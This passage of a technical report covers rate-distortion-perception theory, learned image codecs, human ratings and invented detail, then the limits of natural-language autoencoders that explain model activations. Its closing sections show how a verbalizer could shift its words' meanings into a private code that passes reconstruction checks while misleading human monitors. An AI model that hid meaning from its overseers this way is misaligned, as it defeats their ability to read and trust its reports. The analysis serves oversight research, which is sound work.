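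Requiring realism for whole sequences, without shared randomness, raises the bit rate even for a fair coin, where perfect realism at the symbol level takes no extra bits. A record with 10% errors takes 0.53 bits per toss at the symbol level. For sequences, a formula that Salehkalaibar and colleagues quote gives 0.70 bits. The best scheme encodes a more accurate record, with about 5.3% errors, and the decoder then flips 5.3% of the tosses at random, which brings the error rate to about 10%.

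Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Vector Gaussian Sources with Limited Common Randomness*, work out the cases between no shared randomness and an unlimited supply. For a single normal source with perfect realism, their formula reduces to

$$D = 2\sigma^2\left(1 - \sqrt{(1-2^{-2R})(1-2^{-2(R+C)})}\right)$$

With σ = 1 and one bit of code per number, the definitions compare as follows:

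| What the judge sees | Shared random bits per number | Least error with perfect realism |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Any amount, including none | 0.268 |
| The whole sequence | None | 0.500 |
| The whole sequence | 0.5 | 0.380 |
| The whole sequence | 1 | 0.323 |
| The whole sequence | 2 | 0.282 |
| The whole sequence | Unlimited | 0.268 |
| The sequence together with its code | None | 0.500 |

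One shared bit per number closes about three quarters of the gap. The last row follows from a theorem of Salehkalaibar and colleagues, who prove that under squared error and without shared randomness, perfect realism gives the same rate-distortion tradeoff whether or not realism is measured conditional on the code. A decoder can meet the conditional constraint by adding suitable noise to the most accurate reconstruction.

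Reaching the lowest possible rate with perfect sequence-level realism usually requires H − R shared random bits per symbol, according to Hamdi and Gündüz. A source with entropy H = 8 bits per symbol, compressed to R = 0.1 bits, would need 7.9 shared bits per symbol, 79 times the length of the code. Yet Hamdi and Gündüz know of no neural codec whose designers reported needing large amounts of shared randomness. One possible reason is that the theory models a source as a long run of independent samples, which natural images are not. Another is that the sequence-level constraint is much stricter than anything a viewer would impose.

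### One encoder, many decoders

Zhang and colleagues studied how well a single code can produce both an accurate version and a realistic version of a picture, instead of using a separate code for each. They call a representation universal if one encoder can serve every combination of error and realism possible at its rate, with only the decoder changing.

For a single normal source, with distortion measured by squared error and realism by Wasserstein-2 distance, the same code can provably serve every compromise between accuracy and realism without extra bits. Only the decoder has to change. At one bit per number, the most accurate decoder uses the reconstructions as they are, the perfectly realistic one multiplies them by about 1.155, and every compromise uses a factor in between.

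For other sources, an encoder built only for low squared error can later be used for perfect realism and come close to the error of one designed for it. Zhang and colleagues show that its error is at most twice as large at the same rate, and that the excess is at most half the source's variance. The excess shrinks towards zero at very low and very high rates.

They also tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits and house numbers. They trained one encoder, froze it, and trained several decoders on its codes, each with a different weight on realism. These systems performed only slightly worse than systems with an encoder trained for each setting. The decoders with the most weight on realism produced sharper digits that were less faithful to the originals, and in extreme cases produced a different digit.

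Under the sequence-level constraint without shared randomness, Chen and Khisti describe an equally simple method: blend the blurred reconstruction with a posterior sample. For the normal source at one bit, the error is 0.25 for the blurred reconstruction, 0.50 for the posterior sample, and 0.3125 for an equal blend of the two. The equal blend therefore covers half the distance to perfect realism with only a quarter of the increase in error.

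### Which components get the bits

Universality is only approximate for a source with several normal components of different variances, because the best way to divide the bits among them can depend on the realism limit. Ordinary compression gives no bits to components whose variance is below a cutoff. Under an active realism limit, even the component with the lowest variance gets some bits. This earlier result holds at the symbol level, or with unlimited common randomness. Wang and colleagues analyze whole sequences with limited common randomness.

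With no common randomness and perfect realism, the total error is exactly twice what it would be without the realism requirement. Doubling the error doesn't change which bit allocation minimizes it, so the allocation stays the same and the weak components still get no bits.

With unlimited common randomness, a component with variance γ and r bits has an error of $2\gamma(1-\sqrt{1-2^{-2r}})$ under perfect realism. This error falls so steeply near r = 0 that leaving any component without bits is wasteful. The first hundredth of a bit cuts a component's error by about 12%, compared with 1.4% in ordinary compression.

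In between, there is a cutoff that falls as the supply of shared bits grows, and reaches zero only in the limit. For perfect realism, Wang and colleagues find it by solving

$$\sum_{\ell} \log_2^+\!\left(\frac{\gamma_\ell}{\varpi}\right) = 2R + C$$

where ϖ is the cutoff, R and C are totals for all components, and the plus sign means that negative logarithms count as zero. Take components with variances of 1 and 0.04 that share one bit of code. The cutoff is 0.25 with no shared randomness and 0.125 with one shared random bit. The weaker component gets part of the code only when there are more than about 2.64 shared random bits.

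Reallocating the code bits reduces the error only slightly in this example. With perfect realism and unlimited common randomness, the total error is 0.343 with the best allocation and 0.348 with the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues consider an encoder that divides its code bits in the ordinary way and then distributes the shared random bits as well as it can. They prove that its error is at most about 1.33 times the optimum for any source, rate, supply of shared bits and realism limit, and that the excess is at most 0.29 times the total variance. One encoder can therefore serve every realism limit with a modest increase in error.

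### Where the divergence comes from

All three constraints rest on the assumption that a divergence measures how real something looks. *Alternating Minimization Schemes for Computing Rate-Distortion-Perception Functions with f-Divergence Perception Constraints* (Serra, Stavrou and Kountouris, 2024) calls the divergence constraint a proxy for human perception and notes that the right divergence may depend on the application.

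*A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* tries to derive the divergence from a more basic goal. In Shannon's theory, the decoder estimates the original, which doesn't require matching distributions. The paper instead lets the decoder output any member of the original's "synset", a set of samples that are perceptually similar to it. A divergence between distributions follows from this goal and doesn't have to be added separately. The paper then derives the familiar objective, with separate terms for rate, distortion and realism, as a relaxed version of a tighter bound.

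The derivation explains why the three terms belong together, but it still relies on an assumption about perception, because someone has to decide which pictures count as similar. The paper's example shows that people will disagree about this. A casual viewer may accept any version of a street scene with the right number of cars and pedestrians, whereas an analyst of urban behaviour may also need the pedestrians' poses and the wording of the traffic signs. The paper also requires the members of a synset to follow the distribution of natural signals, so the derivation takes that distribution as a premise. Nobody can list the members of a synset for a real photograph. The derivation gives a reason to use a divergence if we accept the new goal, but it is not evidence that people perceive in this way.

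### A population or a single picture

A deeper objection is that a divergence compares whole distributions of images, while a person looks at one picture. Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, point out that under the usual constraints it isn't meaningful to ask whether an individual reconstruction is realistic. People quickly spot a flaw in one image but miss many differences between distributions. For example, they couldn't tell natural images from images drawn at random from a very large fixed collection of photographs, even though the total variation distance between the two distributions is close to its maximum of 1, because the collection contains only a tiny fraction of possible photographs.

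Conversely, total variation distance can be small even when some outputs are obviously wrong. A decoder that outputs realistic pictures 999 times in 1,000 and pure static the other time can have a distance of only 0.001 from the distribution of real images, but anyone who gets the static will see at once that something is wrong.

*What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) shows that the obvious ways to score the realism of a single picture fail. One is to use the picture's probability under the source. If a coin lands heads very slightly more often than tails, the most probable sequence of tosses is all heads, which we would not call realistic. Another is to use typicality, which measures whether the picture's probability is close to that of the pictures the source usually produces. With a fair coin, every sequence of a given length has the same probability, so all of them are typical,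 including all heads.

Theis argues that both scores answer the wrong question. They describe how a sample behaves if it came from the source, when the question is whether it did. That requires a comparison with other ways in which the sample could have arisen. Theis's proposal, the universal critic, compares the source with every alternative that a computer program can describe:

$$U(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x)$$

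The realism score of x is −log₂ P(x) − K(x), where P(x) is the probability of x under the source and K(x) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A high score means x looks unrealistic. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the first term is always 1,000. An ordinary sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so its score is near zero. A very short program can print 1,000 heads, so that sequence scores close to 1,000.

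A critic can also examine a batch of B samples together. If the samples come from a distribution Q, Theis shows that the average score per sample is at least

$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) - \frac{L}{B}$$

where L is the number of bits needed to describe Q. If a decoder's outputs differ from the source by 2 bits of KL divergence and its distribution takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound guarantees a positive average score once the batch exceeds 500 samples. As B grows, the score per sample approaches the KL divergence itself. A divergence therefore corresponds to an observer with unlimited examples, and a score for single images to an observer with no memory.

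Theis places human observers between these extremes. Someone who sees one output of a decoder that always produces the same beautiful photograph has no reason for suspicion, but will notice the repetition after seeing a few more. The universal critic is an ideal, since no program can compute K(x). It can also detect flaws that no human would notice, so a low score is sufficient but not necessary for a picture to look real. Theis leaves open how far human observers fall short of the universal critic.

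Hamdi and colleagues built a coding theory on this idea. They require that as the run gets longer, the expected score stays bounded for every critic that a computer can approximate from below. This includes critics that few people would think of, such as one that checks the longest streak of heads. In n fair tosses, that streak is close to log₂ n, about 10 in 1,000 tosses, and sequences that people invent can usually be detected because their streaks are too short.

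Although this requirement is severe, Hamdi and colleagues prove that deterministic codes can meet it at the rate R(D,0), the same rate as for perfect symbol-level realism. This holds for sources with finitely many symbols, provided that the batch doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the run. If the batch grows faster than the number of possible runs, the requirement becomes equivalent to perfect sequence-level realism and common randomness matters again. The behavior between these two growth rates is unknown.

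This is because the code's list of possible outputs consists of random draws from the source. Each output is realistic on its own, and only repetition reveals that the outputs come from a list. By the paper's bound, the probability that two samples in a batch of B samples get the same code is at most about B²/2^R, where R is now the total number of bits in the code. For a million pictures with 100-bit codes, that is less than one in 10¹⁷. This may be why no codec has needed a long shared seed. It also means that viewers have no way to enforce the higher of the two penalties, which is 0.50 in the normal example.

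Very short codes are different because they have few possible outputs. A 10-bit code has only 1,024, and if they are equally likely, someone who sees 40 of them has a better than even chance of seeing a repeat. The theorem also concerns the limit of long runs and allows a different bound for each critic, so it doesn't guarantee a low score at any particular length.

Theis notes that the argument also applies to text of any length. The divergence between a machine's descriptions and ordinary English could therefore be very small even if one description in a thousand were gibberish.

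## Image codecs, human ratings and invented detail

Many codecs use an adversarial loss to learn to produce realistic pictures. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell originals from reconstructions, while the codec learns to make reconstructions that the discriminator classifies as originals. Training uses the discriminator's score in place of the divergence in the theorems.

### Two bits for a handwritten digit

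Blau and Michaeli tried this in 2019 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained 98 pairs of encoders and decoders to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] + \lambda\, d_W(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$$

Here Δ is the squared error, d_W is a Wasserstein distance that the discriminator estimates, and λ is the weight on realism. The encoder outputs a few numbers and rounds each to one of L levels, so k numbers take at most k log₂ L bits. The decoder also receives random noise, because otherwise it could produce only one picture per code. The noise is smaller than the gap between levels, so the decoder can still recover the code.

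The results match the theorems. With λ at zero, the digits became blurrier and less varied as the bit rate fell. Raising λ at a fixed rate made the digits more realistic but increased the squared error, and this tradeoff was strongest at the lowest rates. Extra bits could improve realism without adding error.

At two bits, the pairs trained for realism drew convincing digits, but most of them weren't the digit in the original. Two bits allow only four codes for ten digits, so if the digits are equally common, no decoder can show the right one more than 40% of the time. The pair trained only for accuracy had the same limit, but it produced just four blurred shapes, and viewers can at least see from the blur that something is missing. The realistic decoder used the noise to fill in what the code left out, so it drew a different digit each time.

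Blau and Michaeli repeated the experiment with an error measure that also compared the features of a digit classifier. Minimising that error alone gave somewhat better-looking digits, but they were still blurrier and less varied than those from runs with a realism term.

### Codecs and the people who rated them

*High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression* (Mentzer, Toderici and colleagues, 2020) introduced HiFiC, a codec that can compress a colour photograph from 24 bits per pixel to 0.12. Its training loss combines the number of bits, the squared error, an adversarial loss and LPIPS, a distance between deep features that correlates with people's judgements of similarity. The discriminator receives the code along with the picture, so it can reject a natural-looking picture that doesn't match the code. A discriminator given only pictures led to less sharp reconstructions.

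Fourteen people then compared HiFiC with other codecs on 20 photographs, making 4,876 comparisons. The original was always on the right of the screen. On the left, the participant switched between two reconstructions and chose the one that looked closer to the original. Mentzer and colleagues converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

People preferred HiFiC at 0.237 bits per pixel to BPG, a hand-designed codec, at 0.504. They rated HiFiC at 0.120 bits per pixel about the same as BPG at 0.390 and a learned codec trained only for squared error at 0.405. They rated HiFiC's network lower when it was trained without the adversarial loss, which is the realism term. This last comparison matters most for the theory because it separates the effect of the realism term from that of a better network.

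Tatwawadi, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression*, report a much larger study of PICO, Apple's codec for phones. Through an outside company, 610 reviewers made 74,925 blind comparisons, again with the original on display. PICO needed 2.3 to 3 times fewer bits for the same rating than standard and next-generation codecs including AV1, VVC and JPEG AI. The three closest codecs, including HiFiC, needed files 20% to 40% larger than PICO's. Codecs with adversarial or diffusion training generally did much better than those without it. PICO is also fast enough for everyday use, since an iPhone 17 Pro Max can decode a 12-megapixel photograph in 150 milliseconds.

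The codecs with the lowest squared error needed two to three times the bitrate of the realistic ones to get the same human rating. The raters could see the original, so they weren't just rewarding attractive pictures. A viewer may judge sharp grass with slightly misplaced blades to be closer to the original than a green blur. The ratings are strong evidence that squared error is a poor measure of what people mean by "close", but weaker evidence that people would accept false detail in exchange for realism, because the raters may rarely have had to judge a detail that mattered.

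Other recent codecs use far fewer bits. *StableCodec* (2025) reports a study in which 30 people saw an original with eight reconstructions and picked the one most consistent with it. They chose StableCodec's in over 70% of 720 cases, while random picks would have given 12.5%. In a similar study reported in *CADC* (February 2026), 25 people chose CADC's reconstruction in 58.5% of 600 cases, StableCodec's in 29.0% and that of a third codec, DLF, in 12.5%. All three used less than 0.008 bits per pixel. At CADC's rate, a picture of 768 by 512 pixels takes about 370 bytes, roughly as much as a short paragraph of text. Both studies used a set of only 24 photographs, and in both the researchers' own codec won, so the exact percentages are less informative than the size of the gaps.

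### One model for many compromises

Changing HiFiC's balance between accuracy and realism requires retraining it. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (Wang, Bi and Zhang, 2026) avoids this by using an existing diffusion model. A diffusion model is a network that generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time.

1. The encoder and decoder start from the same random seed, a practical form of common randomness, and use the diffusion model to generate the same list of noisy candidates.
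2. The encoder chooses a candidate that could pass for a noisy version of its picture and sends the candidate's position in the list. It repeats this at lower and lower noise levels. Stopping early saves bits but leaves more noise.
3. The decoder removes the remaining noise. A setting called ρ determines how. For normally distributed sources, ρ = 1 gives outputs with the source's exact distribution, and ρ = 0 gives the average of the possible originals.

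For a single normal source, Wang and colleagues prove that this method reaches the rate-distortion-perception function over long runs. They also tested it on the same 24 photographs with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator. Their results include FID, which measures the distance between two sets of pictures (lower is better).

| Bits used | Squared error (×10⁻³), ρ = 0.83 | Squared error (×10⁻³), ρ = 0.95 | FID, ρ = 0.83 | FID, ρ = 0.95 |
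|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest | 13.46 | 14.35 | 147.9 | 88.9 |
| 0.024 per pixel | 6.72 | 6.86 | 59.0 | 38.9 |
| Most | 3.24 | 3.24 | 24.2 | 23.4 |

With the fewest bits, the higher setting cut FID by 40% and raised squared error by less than 7%. With the most bits, there was almost no room to trade one for the other. The formula for a normal source gives the same pattern.

At low bitrates, a high ρ gives vivid colours and sharp edges, but Wang and colleagues warn that the details may be unfaithful to the original. Lowering ρ suppresses the invented detail and makes the picture smoother. The decoder receives the same bits at either setting, so the sharper version contains no more information about the original than the smoother one.

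### How well FID predicts human ratings

FID, short for Fréchet inception distance, is a widely used substitute for the theory's divergence. Researchers feed both sets of pictures through a network trained to classify photographs and record its features. They fit a normal distribution to each set of features and calculate the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu - \hat{\mu}\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma + \hat{\Sigma} - 2(\Sigma\hat{\Sigma})^{1/2}\right)$$

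Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the originals' features, and μ̂ and Σ̂ are those of the reconstructions' features. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Mentzer and colleagues compared FID and five other measures with the ratings from their human study, and none of the six predicted the full human ranking. FID correctly ordered the four versions that shared HiFiC's network and error terms, but it penalised codecs trained for squared error more than people did. It is therefore more useful for tuning one codec than for choosing between different kinds of codec.

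In the PICO study, PICO did best on both the automatic scores and the human ratings. But Tatwawadi and colleagues trained PICO partly on LPIPS and used automatic perceptual scores to help choose the final network, so the match between scores and ratings is not an independent test of those scores. Mentzer and colleagues had already noticed that codecs trained to minimise LPIPS get better LPIPS scores.

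Some of FID's weaknesses follow from its formula, which uses only means and covariances. If a feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability in the originals, and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in the reconstructions, FID is zero, even though a single value of the feature would almost always be enough to tell an original from a reconstruction.

FID also needs many pictures, because it estimates the covariance of the classifier's 2,048 features, a matrix with about two million separate entries. *Multi-Realism Image Compression with a Conditional Generator* (2022) notes that researchers had evaluated several codecs only on sets of 30 or 41 images, too few to estimate FID. A common workaround is to cut each picture into patches and treat every patch as a sample. Wang and colleagues used patches 64 pixels wide for the results in the table. Patches that small can reveal unnatural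 texture, but they can't show whether the whole scene makes sense.

Like any divergence between whole distributions, FID doesn't measure whether each reconstruction matches its own original, even when computed on unlimited pictures. If someone shuffled a codec's outputs so that every user received another user's photograph, FID wouldn't change.

### Sharper pictures from less information

A sharper picture might suggest that the code holds more information about the original. Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, found the opposite. They studied variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a list of noisy numbers called latents. Training penalises the information in the latents, so the network settles on its own rate. The loss was

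$$\lambda\, D_{\text{neural}} + (1-\lambda)\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \beta\,\text{KL}$$

The KL term measures how much information the latents contain about the picture, and β sets how heavily the loss penalizes that information. D_neural was either a distance between deep features or an adversarial loss. Strano and colleagues rescaled the first two terms so that λ controlled only their relative shares.

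The experiments covered two network designs and two datasets, one of faces and one of varied objects, with five values each of λ and β. In every configuration tested, a larger λ led to a lower KL. In the examples, the reconstructions also became sharper, and faces kept their identity better than with squared error alone.

A short proof accounts for part of this. Suppose that the feature network φ never magnifies the difference between two pictures by more than a factor of L. Then

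$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(\hat{x})\|^2 \le L^2\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$$

Any code that keeps the pixel error within D also keeps the feature error within L²D, so meeting the feature limit never takes more bits than meeting the pixel limit, and may take fewer. The encoder can leave out details that don't affect the features, such as the exact position of each hair, and the decoder can fill in something plausible.

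The proof covers only ideal codes, so the evidence that KL keeps falling in a trained network as λ rises is experimental. KL is only an upper bound on the mutual information between the picture and its latents, so a lower KL suggests, but doesn't prove, that the latents hold less information.

This result is consistent with the theorem that realism can require extra bits. The theorem applies when the realism limit tightens and the error limit stays fixed. Strano and colleagues don't hold the pixel error fixed in their experiments, so training can use fewer bits by letting it rise.

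Realistic output doesn't require a code with less information, either. Yan and colleagues prove that when error is measured as squared error, an encoder designed only for accuracy is also optimal for perfect realism. They train an encoder and decoder for squared error, then freeze the encoder and train a second decoder with an adversarial loss. In their experiments on handwritten digits, this worked better than training the encoder and decoder together on a sum of the two losses. Because the adversarial loss doesn't train the encoder, it can't remove information from the code. Strano and colleagues instead use the perceptual and adversarial losses to train the encoder as well as the decoder.

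### Detail that the original doesn't contain

HiFiC sometimes turned very small text into what looked like another script. Mentzer and colleagues warned against using it for medical images or important documents, because a decoder trained for realism can produce pictures very different from the input. Tatwawadi and colleagues found that training with an adversarial loss produces invented detail unless other loss terms tie the output to the original. Their perceptual training made small text illegible, so they used a detector to find text, penalised pixel errors there heavily and weakened the adversarial loss in those areas. This halved the error in text regions. The method works because a detector can find text, but to protect other kinds of detail, a designer would have to anticipate which ones matter.

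Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable in image restoration. They measure uncertainty by the entropy power of the error, which for a normally distributed error is its variance. They also judge realism separately for each damaged input Y. Perfect realism then requires posterior sampling, which makes the reconstruction X̂ independent of the original X once Y is given. The entropy power N of a sum or difference of independent variables is at least the sum of their entropy powers, so

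$$N(X-\hat{X}\,|\,Y) \ge N(X\,|\,Y) + N(\hat{X}\,|\,Y) = 2N(X\,|\,Y)$$

N(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the original image that remains given the damaged version. A decoder that outputs the average of the possible originals adds no uncertainty, while a perfectly realistic decoder at least doubles it.

The doubling depends on judging each input separately. For a normally distributed source, a decoder can match the overall distribution by scaling up its best guesses, which adds no randomness and leaves this kind of uncertainty unchanged. Entropy power also doesn't reflect whether an error misplaces a leaf or alters a house number.

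*A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (Hofer and Böhme, 2024) defines a miscompression as a detail that looks flawless after decompression but means something different from the original. Its provisional taxonomy has three types of change and a "high impact" flag for any change that alters a symbol. The flag is useful because an image of an invoice can be almost perfect by every average measure and still have one wrong digit.

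Scanners made this kind of error long before neural codecs were common. In 2013 David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, scanned a building plan on a Xerox WorkCentre. The plan listed the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the scan showed all three as 14.13. Kriesel's report, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, also included a table of costs in which some sixes had become eights. The wrong digits were clean and properly aligned. Xerox released a software patch the same month.

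The scanners' fault came from symbol matching in JBIG2, a compression format for black-and-white pages. The encoder divides the page into small patches, stores one copy of each shape and reuses it wherever another patch looks similar enough. If the similarity test is too loose, the encoder replaces one digit with another. The result looks realistic because every shape came from real print, even though the scanners had no neural network and nobody had trained them for realism.

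So sharp errors can occur without a realism penalty, whenever a system replaces an uncertain piece with a clean one and doesn't mark the replacement. The scanners also differ from the codec that had only two bits per digit. Their encoder received the correct digit and discarded it, whereas two bits can't identify all ten digits.

### What people can judge without the original

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, show how misleading it can be to judge the output alone. When they pushed existing codecs below their usual bitrates, objects became deformed and important parts of the scene disappeared. Their own codec, RAE-CoD, which works with the features of a vision network instead of pixels, still produces recognisable scenes when a 256 by 256 pixel picture is compressed to 16 bits.

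Zhang and colleagues used a vision-language model as a judge. Without seeing the original, the model rated how recognisable the contents of the reconstruction were, and their quality, meaning how well formed they were. It also listed the contents of both images, and a separate step compared the lists to score consistency. As the bitrate fell, recognisability stayed between 86.7 and 87.2 out of 100 and quality between 69.2 and 70.7, but consistency fell from 61.5 to 17.2. Anyone who saw only the first two scores would think the codec worked almost equally well at every bitrate.

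The scores come from one model, and the accompanying human study had only ten participants, who chose between codecs, so it is unclear whether human ratings would be as flat. But if raters see only the output, whether they are people or models, their average rating depends only on which outputs the codec produces and how often. Like FID, it wouldn't change if someone shuffled the outputs among the users.

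Such ratings can still show that pictures look natural, objects are well formed and text is readable. If raters do no better than chance at telling reconstructions from photographs, the codec is realistic enough for people viewing images as the raters did. Raters can also notice when a picture contradicts itself or what they already know. A careful reader of Kriesel's scan might have wondered why three rooms of different sizes had the same area, but could not have spotted the error from the shapes of the digits.

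Ratings of the output alone can't establish accuracy, which requires a comparison with the original. An experimenter could make that comparison instead of the rater, by asking people to read the numbers from a scan and checking their answers against the original document. That test would have exposed the Xerox fault, whereas people asked how clear the scans looked would probably have rated them highly. Showing raters the original helps, but choosing the closer of two reconstructions doesn't show that either is correct in every detail that matters.

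Decoding the same code several times with different random noise can provide another check. Zhang and colleagues found that, at 16 bits, changing the noise could change the identity of objects or the layout of the scene. Details that change between decodings can't have come from the code, but details that stay the same may still be false, because a decoder can invent the same thing every time or the encoder may have stored the wrong thing. For example, a file from one of the faulty Xerox scanners shows the same wrong number every time anyone opens it.

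## Why a constraint on the code differs from a constraint on the output

Rate-distortion-perception theory applies only partly to legibility, because a description of an activation has no original description to be checked against. The original is a vector, and training compares it only with another vector, which the reader never sees. With a scan, by contrast, anyone who doubts a number can compare it with the paper original.

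### The two optimisation problems

For an image codec, Blau and Michaeli pose this problem:

$$\min_{p(\hat{x}|x)} I(X;\hat{X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D, \quad d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \le P$$

For a natural language autoencoder that has to write ordinary English, the corresponding problem is:

$$\min_{p(z|h),\;g} I(H;Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\|H-g(Z)\|^2 \le D, \quad d(q, p_Z) \le P$$

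Here H is the activation, Z is the text the verbalizer writes, g is the reconstructor, and q is the distribution of ordinary English descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cap the length of the text and minimise the error, instead of minimising the rate, but the components are the same.

In the codec's problem, both constraints apply to X̂, the picture that people look at. The divergence constraint makes X̂ look like a photograph, and the distortion constraint keeps it close to the original.

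In the autoencoder's problem, the divergence applies to the text Z, while the distortion applies to g(Z), the rebuilt activation. Only g links the two, and training can change g. If the verbalizer starts using its messages in a new way, g can learn the new usage, and the error returns to its old value.

If we added a term for the distortion between the activation and the text itself, we couldn't use squared error, because we can't subtract a sentence from a vector. Any other measure of how badly a sentence fits an activation would have to include an account of what the activation means, which is what we are using the autoencoder to find out.

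Stricter definitions of realism don't avoid this problem. The conditional constraint that Salehkalaibar and colleagues analysed requires realism separately for each code, but it still applies to the decoder's output. The guarantee that perfect realism at most doubles the squared error doesn't transfer either, because its proof has the decoder draw a plausible original, which here would be an activation rather than a sentence.

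### Four activations and four messages

Suppose a model has four equally common kinds of activation, and the verbalizer has one message for each. To make the error easy to calculate, let the activations be the corners of a square.

| Activation | What the model is doing | Ordinary message | Shifted message |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Suspecting a test | "It suspects a test" | "It thinks the user is a child" |
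| (1, −1) | Taking the user for a child | "It thinks the user is a child" | "It has noticed a bug" |
| (−1, −1) | Noticing a bug | "It has noticed a bug" | "It is planning a rhyme" |
| (−1, 1) | Planning a rhyme | "It is planning a rhyme" | "It suspects a test" |

With the ordinary messages, the reconstructor can recover every activation exactly, so the error is zero. Each of the four messages appears 25% of the time, so the rate is two bits. If ordinary descriptions also use them equally often, the divergence is zero.

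Suppose the verbalizer now switches to the shifted messages. A reconstructor that still reads them in the ordinary way rebuilds a neighbouring corner each time, for a squared error of 4. Always guessing the mean activation, (0, 0), would give an error of only 2, so the fraction of variance explained drops from 1 to −1. Once the reconstructor learns the new pairings, the error returns to zero. Each message still appears 25% of the time, and the rate, distortion and divergence are all unchanged. But a person who reads the messages as English is wrong every time, as the reconstructor was before retraining, because nobody has taught them the new pairings.

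The four messages can be paired with the four activations in 24 ways, and nine of these give every activation the wrong message. A heavier penalty can't help choose between the pairings, because the penalty is zero for all 24. A better judge of English can't help either, since every pairing produces the same four sentences in the same proportions. Denamganaï has proved the part of this argument about reconstruction error, but the part about the divergence is this report's inference.

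An independent reconstructor could expose the shift. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* substitutes one for the original and calls wording that only the original verbalizer and reconstructor can use a "co-adapted private code". In the example, an independent reconstructor trained on ordinary English would score −1 where the original scores 1. It must not be trained on the verbalizer's output, or it will learn the same private convention.

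### When some messages are more common than others

The example relies on the four messages being equally likely. Suppose instead that the four kinds of activation make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the total, and that ordinary descriptions use the four messages in the same proportions. Swapping the two rarest messages now changes the distribution, with a total variation of 0.1 and a KL divergence of 0.1 bits, so the penalty favours the ordinary meanings. With four different probabilities, only one of the 24 pairings leaves the distribution unchanged.

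This protection is weaker than it looks, because English has many ways to say the same thing. Suppose the four messages have four, three, two and one paraphrases respectively, each used 10% of the time. The verbalizer could then redistribute them like this:

| What the model is doing | Share of activations | Paraphrases that the verbalizer now uses |
|---|---|---|
| Suspecting a test | 40% | One about a child, two about a bug, one about a rhyme |
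| Taking the user for a child | 30% | Three about a test |
| Noticing a bug | 20% | One about a test, one about a child |
| Planning a rhyme | 10% | One about a child |

Every paraphrase still appears 10% of the time. The reconstructor can still recover each kind of activation exactly because no two kinds share a paraphrase, but the reader is wrong every time. If one meaning accounted for more than half of the messages, some of its paraphrases would have to keep their ordinary sense, but the rest could still mislead.

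The protection also depends on the reference distribution having the right frequencies. A large collection of English text shows how often people write that something is a test, but not how often a particular model represents something as a possible test. If the reference had the frequencies of the two rarest messages swapped, the penalty would favour the swapped meanings over the correct ones.

### What Denamganaï proved

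Denamganaï generalised the point about reconstruction. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, so that different texts stay different but may change their meanings. Applying σ to an autoencoder means that the verbalizer writes σ(z) wherever it used to write z, and the reconstructor undoes σ before it reads. Writing AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor, the new pair gives

$$(AR \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ AV) = AR \circ AV$$

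The decoder undoes the relabelling, so any score that depends only on how accurately activations are reconstructed from the text is the same for every relabelling.

The second proposition is about a monitor M, a person or program that reads the text and ranks several accounts of the activation, one true and the others false. Let J_M be the monitor's success at this. Then

$$J_M(\sigma \circ AV) = J_{M \circ \sigma}(AV)$$

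On the left, the verbalizer has changed the meanings of its words. On the right, the verbalizer is unchanged, but the monitor reads each text z as σ(z). The two changes affect the monitor's success equally, so the usefulness of an explanation depends on whether the verbalizer and the monitor use words the same way. If a relabelling swaps each true claim with the claim in one of the false accounts, a monitor that takes the text at face value picks the false account. If the relabelling is random, the monitor does no better on average than it would with an unrelated text.

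No reconstruction score can therefore guarantee that explanations are useful to a monitor who takes them at face value. Denamganaï traces the problem to the philosopher David Lewis's work on signalling games, in which a signal means only what its sender and receiver have settled on. The verbalizer's receiver during training is the reconstructor, so the person who later reads the explanations had no part in settling what they mean.

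A third proposition limits what an explanation can add. Let Y be a fact that the transcript T alone settles, such as whether the user asked about trademarks. Then

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;H) \le I(Y;T)$$

The explanation can't contain more information about such a fact than the activation does, and the activation can't contain more than the transcript. Explanations are therefore most valuable for facts that the transcript doesn't settle, such as whether the model suspects a test. A reader also can't catch a changed meaning in the explanation of those facts by checking the transcript.

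Denamganaï notes that the propositions compare relabelled versions of a single autoencoder. Good reconstruction and usefulness might still go together among the autoencoders that training produces, and the four-message example suggests one reason. If the verbalizer and the reconstructor already use the ordinary meanings, changing one message in the verbalizer alone raises the error for that activation from 0 to at least 4. The two would have to change together to reach the shifted convention without a period of bad reconstruction. Training may therefore tend to preserve the ordinary meanings in a pair that starts with them.

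The starting point therefore matters a lot. In early experiments without a first phase of training on ordinary summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs degenerate into garbled text while reconstruction improved. Even with a good start, private conventions could develop from differences in wording that the reconstructor doesn't yet use. If the reconstructor treats "big" and "large" alike, the verbalizer can use "big" for some activations and "large" for others without making reconstruction worse, and the reconstructor can then learn to use the difference to tell those activations apart.

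### Digits that changed places

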